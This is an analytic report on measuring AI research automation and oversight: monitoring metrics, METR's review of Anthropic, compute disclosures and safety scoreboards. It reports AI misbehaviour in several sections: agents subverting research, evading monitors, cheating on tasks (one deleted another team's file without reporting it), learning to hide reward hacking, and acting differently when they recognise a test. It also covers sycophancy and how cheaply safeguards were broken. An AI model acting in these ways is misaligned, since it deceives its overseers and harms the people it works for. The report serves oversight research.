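Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. If AI does the routine coding, researchers have more time for review, although they may spend it making models more capable. But agents also produce more code and experiments than people would, and the errors may be harder to spot. Researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to catch mistakes, and the company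 may employ fewer of them.

Chan and colleagues track changes in oversight demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for safety. Their metrics can therefore show that the gap is widening even when people disagree about its size.

### Fourteen metrics

| Type | Metric | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on AI research tasks | Automation, progress |
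| | AI compared with people and with mixed teams | Automation, progress, demand |
| | Detection rate in oversight tests | Capacity |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage | Demand |
| | Fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Automation, progress |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Automation, progress, capacity |
| | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Automation, achieved, demand |
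| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Automation, achieved |
| | Defects by level of review | Achieved, demand |
| | Subversion incidents | Demand |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers | Automation, progress, capacity, achieved |
| | How the company uses its computing power | Automation |
| | Capital share of research spending | Automation |
| | What AI may do without human approval | Automation, demand |

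Ten of the 14 metrics help measure how much research AI does, but only three help measure oversight capacity and four help measure oversight achieved. Some of the automation metrics are also much easier to collect. Companies can calculate capital share from their existing accounts, but tracking defects would require a new system that labels AI-generated work and follows it over time.

**Detection rate.** In an oversight test, the company instructs an AI system to subvert research in an isolated copy of its working environment, and counts how often its monitoring catches the attempt. METR has tested the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic this way. The result indicates the company's capacity for oversight, but it cannot fully show how well the company watches its real research, or show how often AI would attempt sabotage without being told to. Chan and colleagues recommend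 reporting the rate for each type of task as well as overall. If monitoring catches all 90 easy attempts and five of ten hard ones, the overall rate is 95 per cent, but the rate for hard attempts is 50 per cent.

**Defects by level of review.** The company samples AI-generated work and records what kind of review each item had, whether it had defects, how severe they were and when someone found them. Suppose that 2 per cent of reviewed code changes and 10 per cent of unreviewed ones reach users with a defect. Also suppose that each change takes half an hour to review and the company has staff time for 800 reviews.

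| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Changes reviewed | 800 | 800 |
| Defects in reviewed changes | 16 | 16 |
| Defects in unreviewed changes | 20 | 320 |
| Overall defect rate | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Oversight demand (hours) | 500 | 2,000 |
| Oversight achieved (hours) | 400 | 400 |
| Oversight gap (hours) | 100 | 1,600 |

The overall defect rate more than doubles, although the AI is no more error-prone and the reviewers are just as good. Splitting the data by level of review shows that the increase comes from the growing number of unreviewed changes. If people agree on how much review each change needs, measuring both the review needed and the review done in hours also shows how large the gap is.

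Real data would be harder to interpret. Reviewers probably choose the riskiest changes, so reviewed work might have more defects than unreviewed work even if review helps. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which of several similar changes to review. Recent work will also look better than it is, because people have had less time to find its defects.

**Subversion incidents** are attempts by AI systems to undermine real research, for example by manipulating test results or hiding misbehaviour. Attempts that the company stops still count, because more attempts mean the research needs more oversight. But it can be hard to tell subversion from a misunderstood instruction, and the company can count only what it detects. If it detects half of 20 attempts one year and 80 per cent of 20 attempts the next, its count rises from 10 to 16 with no change in the AI's behaviour.

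**Capital share.** This is the share of research spending that goes on computing power, or compute:

capital share = 100 × compute costs for R&D / total R&D costs

The capital share of research spending, meaning the share that goes on compute, should rise as AI replaces human labour, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $600 million on compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on other research costs, so its capital share is 60 per cent. The share would rise to 71 per cent if AI let the company halve its spending on staff, but it would rise by the same amount if the price of compute went up by 60 per cent and the company bought as much as before.

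Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each is ambiguous alone. Data on how the company uses its compute would help explain the rise in capital share, because automation should increase the compute used to run models for the company's own staff. The detection rate would help explain the rise in subversion incidents. More AI involvement in major decisions may be harmless if the AI is reliable, and defects may matter little in minor code, but an increase in both involvement and defects would be a serious warning.

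Even a combined set of metrics would include many lagging indicators and rely mostly on data that the companies collect themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that AI at the "leads" level makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, while at the "collaborates"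 level it works alongside people. The automation scale comes from Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research.

An AI judge rates the work on this scale. Its ratings exactly matched staff ratings 59 per cent of the time, while pairs of staff matched each other only 35 per cent of the time. This can happen if the judge tends to pick the most common answer. Suppose a share *q* of staff choose the most common level for a task. Two people both choose it with probability *q*², so they must agree at least that often. If they agree 35 per cent of the time, *q* can be at most √0.35, or 59 per cent.

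If both figures come from comparable tasks and staff rate them independently, the judge does about as well as any judge could. The larger problem is the scale, because two members of staff usually put the same work at different levels, and a more accurate judge would not clarify what "leads" means.

The rise since February is too large to dismiss as random error. The judge put less than 1 per cent of tasks at the "leads" level that month, so it must have wrongly put less than 1 per cent there. But such errors may have become more common since then, because more work may now be close to the line between collaborating and leading.

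Anthropic also froze its list of 542 task categories, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. Without a fixed list, AI's share could rise just because the company had added tasks that AI does well. But a fixed list misses the new work that automation creates, such as reviewing AI logs. Suppose the list covers 100 hours of work, of which AI leads 26. If people then spend another 30 hours checking AI output, AI leads only 20 per cent of all the work, but the measured share is still 26 per cent. A fixed list can also understate automation if agents run many experiments of a kind that nobody ran before.

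Price statisticians deal with this by updating the basket regularly and measuring both the old and new versions for a time so they can join the two series. Anthropic could do the same and also publish the share of current work that falls outside the original basket.

### What one block in 47,000 means

Anthropic's second measurement includes the rate at which its systems block decisions by AI agents, about one in 47,000. This could mean that agents rarely do anything wrong or that the systems miss most of what they do wrong. The number of blocks depends on both:

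blocks = harmful decisions × detection rate + false alarms

Suppose agents make 47 million decisions, which would produce about 1,000 blocks. If there are no false alarms, very different behaviour could produce the same number of blocks.

| Detection rate | Harmful decisions | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

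The block rate is therefore hard to interpret without a detection rate from oversight tests. Even that detection rate is only a guide, because the attempts testers design may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own. The detection rate can also go out of date. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

A fall in the block rate is just as ambiguous. Wheatley notes that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents, so one request can involve many more decisions. If agents make ten times as many decisions and the number of harmful ones doubles, the share that are harmful falls by 80 per cent. A dashboard should therefore show the total number of blocks as well as the rate, and how serious the blocked actions were. It should also show how many blocks reviewers later judged to be false alarms, since a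 system could block more decisions by becoming less accurate.

### Compute as a measure of safety effort

Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety in the one week it reported. That share can change when large training runs start or finish, even if the amount of safety work stays the same. For example, if safety work uses 6 units of compute and other research uses 94, safety's share is 6 per cent. If a training run that used 50 of those 94 units ends, the share rises to 12 per cent. An average over several months would be more informative than a figure for one week.

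Compute is also only one input to research, and it doesn't measure results. Some safety research needs little computing power but many skilled people, so safety's share of staff time could be much higher than its share of compute. The results from each unit of compute can also change. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because its progress is harder to measure. If AI doubled what each unit of compute achieves in capability research but raised it by only 20 per cent in safety research, safety's output relative to capability research would fall by 40 per cent, even though its share of compute stayed at 6 per cent.

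Compute is still worth including on a dashboard. In the passage Wheatley quotes, Anthropic calls it one of "the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and outsiders may find it easier to check than a judgement about who led a project. But the safety share of compute should appear beside a measure of results, such as the detection rate, because neither alone shows whether extra safety spending is working.

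### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining whether the company's AI research had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic shared internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to test those models itself. METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It accepts no payment for its work but does accept access to companies' models and free use of them, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

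*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

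The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4.

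The ratio also depends on the baseline period. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025. If its scores had risen by 10 points a year during that period and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9. With a more typical baseline of 13.5 points a year, it would be 1.4.

The estimate also depends on internal models that the public cannot see. Adding recent ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by normal growth, but that the internal ones make a lasting acceleration more likely. An outside dashboard that uses release dates may therefore show a change in pace months late.

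METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice. METR considers this figure very uncertain, and one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it need not conflict with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the steps have to follow one another, then

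overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / *s*)

Suppose researchers' own work takes half the time needed to produce a better model, and waiting for training runs and experiments takes the other half. Making their work 12 times faster would make the whole process only about 1.8 times faster.

By the same formula, if the 26 per cent of research work that Claude leads took 26 per cent of the time and AI now finished it instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead for the pace to come close to doubling. Globaïa's summary of METR's assessment is consistent with this, attributing the acceleration mainly to AI helping researchers, not to AI working alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides similar evidence from an Epoch AI experiment. When AI agents had to invent a training method independently,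 their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the gain from a method that human researchers had recently developed.

This could change quickly, because the last steps to be automated matter most. If AI made 95 per cent of the work instant, the process could be at most 20 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. Automating the final 5 per cent would remove that limit, yet the measured share of work automated would rise by only five percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem and give high-level research direction as an example of a task that might be automated last.

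#### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

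Anthropic redacted the information on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing research methods could speed up AI development elsewhere. But the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and readers cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive metrics only with auditors or government decision makers, which would let more than one outside group examine the evidence without making it public. A dashboard that includes METR's estimate should show the full range of 1.3 to 3 and state that most of the key evidence is not public.

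### Verified compute disclosures

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace", or slow down, the improvement of AI so that safety measures can catch up. Companies would need a way to show one another that they are doing so. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to check that the records are accurate and that they cover all of the company's compute.

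Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of shutting down the computers depends on this kind of verification. For example, a rule against starting a large training run without approval works only if auditors can confirm that none of the company's data centres is running one. He says he has medium confidence in the argument.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the disclosures could work:

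1. The company logs every computing job, with details such as who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. It converts the time used on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sorts the jobs into categories.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example of a company that is not pacing, 64 per cent of compute goes to research to make models more capable and 4 per cent to other research. Serving customers takes 19 per cent, and another 2 per cent serves customers in ways that also feed back into training. Programs that check for misuse take 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. In an example with pacing, total capability work falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent of compute serves customers.

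The safety share in the first example depends on what one counts. Other research is 4 per cent of all compute but about 6 per cent of research compute. Adding the checks for misuse raises the share of all compute to 8 per cent. Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent would need equally clear definitions before anyone could compare it with another company's.

Sorting the research is harder still, because some projects improve both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen would count these mixed projects as capability research, so that a company could not use them to inflate its safety share. They admit that they cannot define capability work precisely. To let outsiders check the sorting, they want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects classified as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in this category had been misclassified,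 a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. The chance would fall to 26 per cent if only a hundredth had been.

They believe that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company had strong reasons to mislead. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, auditors could easily confirm a cut in capability work from 66 to 20 per cent. But the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that goes to other research, so the disclosures would be much more useful for verifying a slowdown than for tracking how much compute goes to safety.

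In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pacing by capability instead. Each company would adopt capability limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures.

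Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is e^loss when loss is in natural logarithms. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely pieces of text. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. But as Kaplan explains, loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as coding and solving science problems, so a model could become much better at research without any change in its loss.

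The oversight milestone also needs a number, which could be a detection rate. Suppose a company had to show, before crossing the next limit, that it catches at least 95 per cent of sabotage attempts. For 95 per cent confidence, its monitoring would have to catch all of 59 independent test attempts, or all but one of at least 93.

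## Safety scores for AI models and companies

Outsiders need an AI company's permission to run oversight tests inside it, but they can test the models it releases and read the safety policies it publishes. Several organisations publish scores based on what they find. These scores are the easiest figures to put on the safety-margin side of a dashboard, but some measure only a narrow part of safety, and some may rise just because models become more capable.

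### One score or seventeen

Two scoreboards for AI models launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis, which produces the capability index that Globaïa charts, combines five evaluations into one Safety Index. Gray Swan, a security start-up, reports 17 benchmarks separately.

The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same kind. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. The score is a mean that gives refusals the larger weight. Written as an arithmetic mean, it is

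safety score = *w* × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − *w*) × share of harmless requests answered

where *w* is more than one half. Suppose *w* is two thirds. A model that refuses everything then scores 67, one that answers everything scores 33, and one that handles 90 per cent of each kind correctly scores 90. With a geometric mean, both of the extreme models would score zero, so the type of mean determines how far caution can make up for unhelpfulness.

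Artificial Analysis adapted one of the five evaluations from *FORTRESS* (2025), for which experts wrote prompts to get past a model's safeguards on subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and financial crime. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, which helps identify models that refuse to discuss a whole subject.

The first version of the Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or child abuse. It omits bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, which depends on context. Later versions may test for deception and malicious tool use by agents. Artificial Analysis introduces the index by mentioning recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing their goals, but the index tests whether models refuse harmful requests, which does not measure that behaviour.

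Artificial Analysis also tests open and closed models under different conditions. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include safety filters, but runs open models itself without such filters. This is meant to imitate a determined attacker, who could remove the filter from a downloaded model. Suppose two identical models each refuse 85 per cent of harmful requests, and a filter on the closed one blocks four fifths of the rest. The closed model would score 97 per cent and the open one 85. This comparison is fair for judging the risk of misuse, but it could mislead a hospital that planned to run the open model behind its own filter.

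Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers nine risk areas. Five closely match areas in a risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis published with its index, work that Gray Swan supported as one of several partners. The other four are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table shows results for three models. The misuse columns show the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, and the last column shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

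| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra does best in every column, but its lead varies widely. Neon's rate is about twice Astra's for biological misuse and ten times Astra's for cheating. A combined score would hide this. One drawback of separate results is their uneven coverage. Gray Swan lists 16 results for Astra but only 8 for Neon, and has tested 54 models for chemical misuse but only 20 for cheating.

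The cheating test described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. The highest rates were 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

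Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model could score about 4 per cent by cheating occasionally in many scenarios, or by cheating every time in one and never in the others. A buyer would need the results for each scenario to know which.

### How one model can rank high and low

Refusing harmful requests and working honestly are different abilities, so a model can do well on the Safety Index and badly on the tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs on Gray Swan's test. It also scored 17.0 per cent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7 per cent for dark patterns (steering users against their own interests); lower is better for both. None of these results counts towards the Safety Index, so Hydrogen could score highly on it by handling questions about weapons well.

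Conversely, a model that refused every question about chemistry would have a perfect record on Gray Swan's chemical misuse test, but it would lose points on the Safety Index for each harmless question it refused.

A third scoreboard comes from Arena, a company that ranks AI models. It tested 15 open models on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was second best, complying in 8.4 per cent of runs, compared with an average of about 15 per cent. Yet InternetUA reports that open models from Moonshot and other developers were among the worst cheaters on Gray Swan's test. It does not name the Moonshot model, which may not have been Kimi K3.1 Pro.

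Arena ran each request five times. The average model complied at least once on 28.8 per cent of requests, nearly double the single-attempt rate of about 15 per cent, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk from an attacker who repeats a request. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to about 56 per cent. The actual increase was smaller because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same requests.

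A model's safety score depends partly on what the test counts as a refusal. In 29.5 per cent of cases in Arena's test, a model refused only after it had used a tool. A test that scored only the final answer would count those cases as safe.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from an AI model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dashboard could use this measure to report, for example, that breaking a model's safeguards had become twice as expensive.

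### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess company practices that a model's test results do not show, such as whether its developer would delay a dangerous release or protect an employee who reported a problem. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain.

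The institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

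Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If experts weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each would count for 4.2 per cent of the overall score in existential safety and 1.7 per cent in information sharing. Each expert instead decides how much each indicator matters. This lets experts respond to an unusually serious problem, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out the actual weights or see how much the experts disagreed.

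Letter grades can exaggerate small changes in score. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. By the following July its score had fallen to 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and it received a C. In the meantime, the panel had gained a member and the institute had added two indicators. Either change could account for the 0.03 drop.

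SaferAI, another non-profit, assesses a narrower subject in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

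Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, while the median was 18. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 per cent, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting policies that already exist.

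Because Stelling and colleagues published their weights and scores, anyone can test how much the ranking depends on the weights. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but Google DeepMind would move ahead if the weight on reducing risks rose from a quarter to a third and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if the weight on governance fell below about 19 per cent.

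The table compares the two assessments for the five companies that both cover.

| Company | Institute's grade for frameworks, December 2025 | SaferAI score, December 2025 | Institute's grade for frameworks, July 2026 | Institute's overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | C− | 1.32 |
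| xAI | D+ | 16% | D | 0.65 |

In December 2025 the institute and SaferAI both put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top and xAI at or near the bottom, but they disagreed about Google DeepMind. The institute's experts graded its framework level with the leaders, while SaferAI placed it just below Meta's, largely because of its discretionary wording. Where the two agree, their ratings are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on its evidence in 2026. They are therefore likely to reach similar conclusions and to share any mistakes in that material.

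Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B− after the company weakened its commitment to pause development. One of the institute's experts wrote that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also praised the framework's detail, which may have outweighed the weaker commitment in the grading. A dashboard that showed only the grade would suggest that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

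Both assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process works, so a company could gain points for a danger threshold set too high to be useful. Companies may also break their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

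A company's grade is also a poor guide to any one of its models. Google DeepMind came third in the institute's ranking, but its models' cheating rates range from 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### When safety scores follow capability

If more capable models automatically get higher safety scores, the two halves of a paired dashboard measure much the same thing. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tested for this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

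Researchers gave dozens of language models standard capability tests and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one capability score. They then compared that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models' resistance to attempts to get past their safeguards was much less closely related to capability. More capable models scored considerably worse for safety on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

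A correlation of 0.8 means that capability can account for 64 per cent of the variation in a safety score. Suppose a capability index rises from 100 to 150 while such a safety score rises from 60 to 90. Both have grown by half, but this doesn't show that safety has kept pace, because the safety score might have risen almost as much without any safety work. A strong negative correlation is equally unhelpful. The weapons test is another measure of capability, with a high score counted as bad, so it belongs on the load side.

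Ren's results do not prove that safety work was ineffective. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so their safety scores would rise with capability even if the training caused the entire improvement. Gains that come from capability can also make users safer, for instance when a model gets better at recognising a disguised request for a weapon. Such gains matter to someone choosing between models, but they are poor evidence that safety work is keeping up with capability.

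The models in that study are now old, and recent results vary more between models of similar capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet Fable cheated about five times as often on Gray Swan's test. Inkling 2 Small complied least often on Arena's test, at 3.6 per cent. General capability evidently does not determine these results. But within OpenAI's latest pair, the flagship Astra did better than the cheaper Sol on all three tests in the table, as one would expect if capability helped.

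Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models and take the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's index of companies. This could be because wealthy developers can afford larger safety teams, or because some indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, matter most for companies with advanced models. The index covers only nine companies, which is too few to separate these explanations.

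One way to make a safety score more informative is to compare it with the score that models of similar capability usually get:

adjusted safety score = actual score − score expected at that capability

Suppose models at 150 on Epoch's index usually score 70 on a safety test, and the expected score rises by 0.4 for each additional point on the index. The expected score for a model at 174 is then about 80. That score would be ten points better than expected for a model at 150. Artificial Analysis charts its Safety Index against model intelligence, so readers can make this comparison by eye.

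The adjusted score shows which developers do better than their peers, but it can hide a change that affects everyone. If every model's safety score fell by 20 points, the expected score would fall too and the adjusted scores would stay the same. A dashboard should therefore show the original score beside the adjusted one.

### When models learn the test

A score becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The easiest way for a company to improve its grade may be to rewrite a policy or sign a pledge. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave credit for signing safety commitments to some companies that had no safety framework, although one expert dismissed such commitments as generic. The institute also publishes advice on how each company could raise its score with modest effort. This advice is useful if it leads to independent audits or better protection for whistleblowers, but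 less so if companies change only their documents.

Training can cause the same problem in models. Developers often train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and some use an automated monitor to penalise cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They propose confining what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this also removed some cheating that the monitor could not detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors. If a developer has used penalties, a low cheating rate could mean that the model is more honest or that it hides its cheating better.

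Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI has reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the AIAIAI.FYI news feed *AI safety*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2 per cent. If its successor recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, although the two models behave identically in real use. Better recognition is a result of capability, so this would be another way for a safety score to rise with capability.

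Alignment benchmarks test whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Companies report results on these benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She added that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. She considers it premature to audit companies' safety claims because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

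Benchmark designers can partly guard against gaming by keeping the questions private and publishing the method. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in its index of model decision-making from 25 to 45 per cent to guard against gaming, and dropped a saturated safety test from that index. Its separate Safety Index is more exposed to gaming because four of its five evaluations are public.

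Private questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it may still recognise the style of a test, and a developer can still train it on similar questions. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness Cotra wants, because outsiders cannot check whether a private question is fair. METR chose a compromise when it investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra notes that the team published its methods but not its prompts.

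Splitting a test into public and private halves allows a direct check for memorisation. *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, has 1,010 prompts, of which 500 are public. If a model fails on about 10 per cent of prompts and the two halves are equally difficult, its failure rates on them would rarely differ by more than four percentage points by chance. A model that did much better on the public half would probably have learned from those prompts. This check cannot detect a model that recognises both halves as tests, because it would do equally well on both. Detecting that requires evidence from real use, such as companies' records of cheating and of blocked actions.

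## Preparedness scores for countries

If an AI company's safeguards fail, hospitals, power companies and government agencies will have to deal with the consequences. The margin side of a dashboard therefore needs some measure of how well a country could cope. Preparedness scores are meant to measure this, but they are hard to check because the disasters they cover are rare. One exception is the Global Health Security Index, which was published in late 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers have since compared its scores with what happened in each country.

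### The best-prepared country in the world

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, produced the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The 2019 edition scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 34 indicators and 85 sub-indicators in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and the risk environment, which covered broader conditions such as political stability and government effectiveness. The average score was about 40. The United States came first overall, with 83.5, and in four of the six categories.

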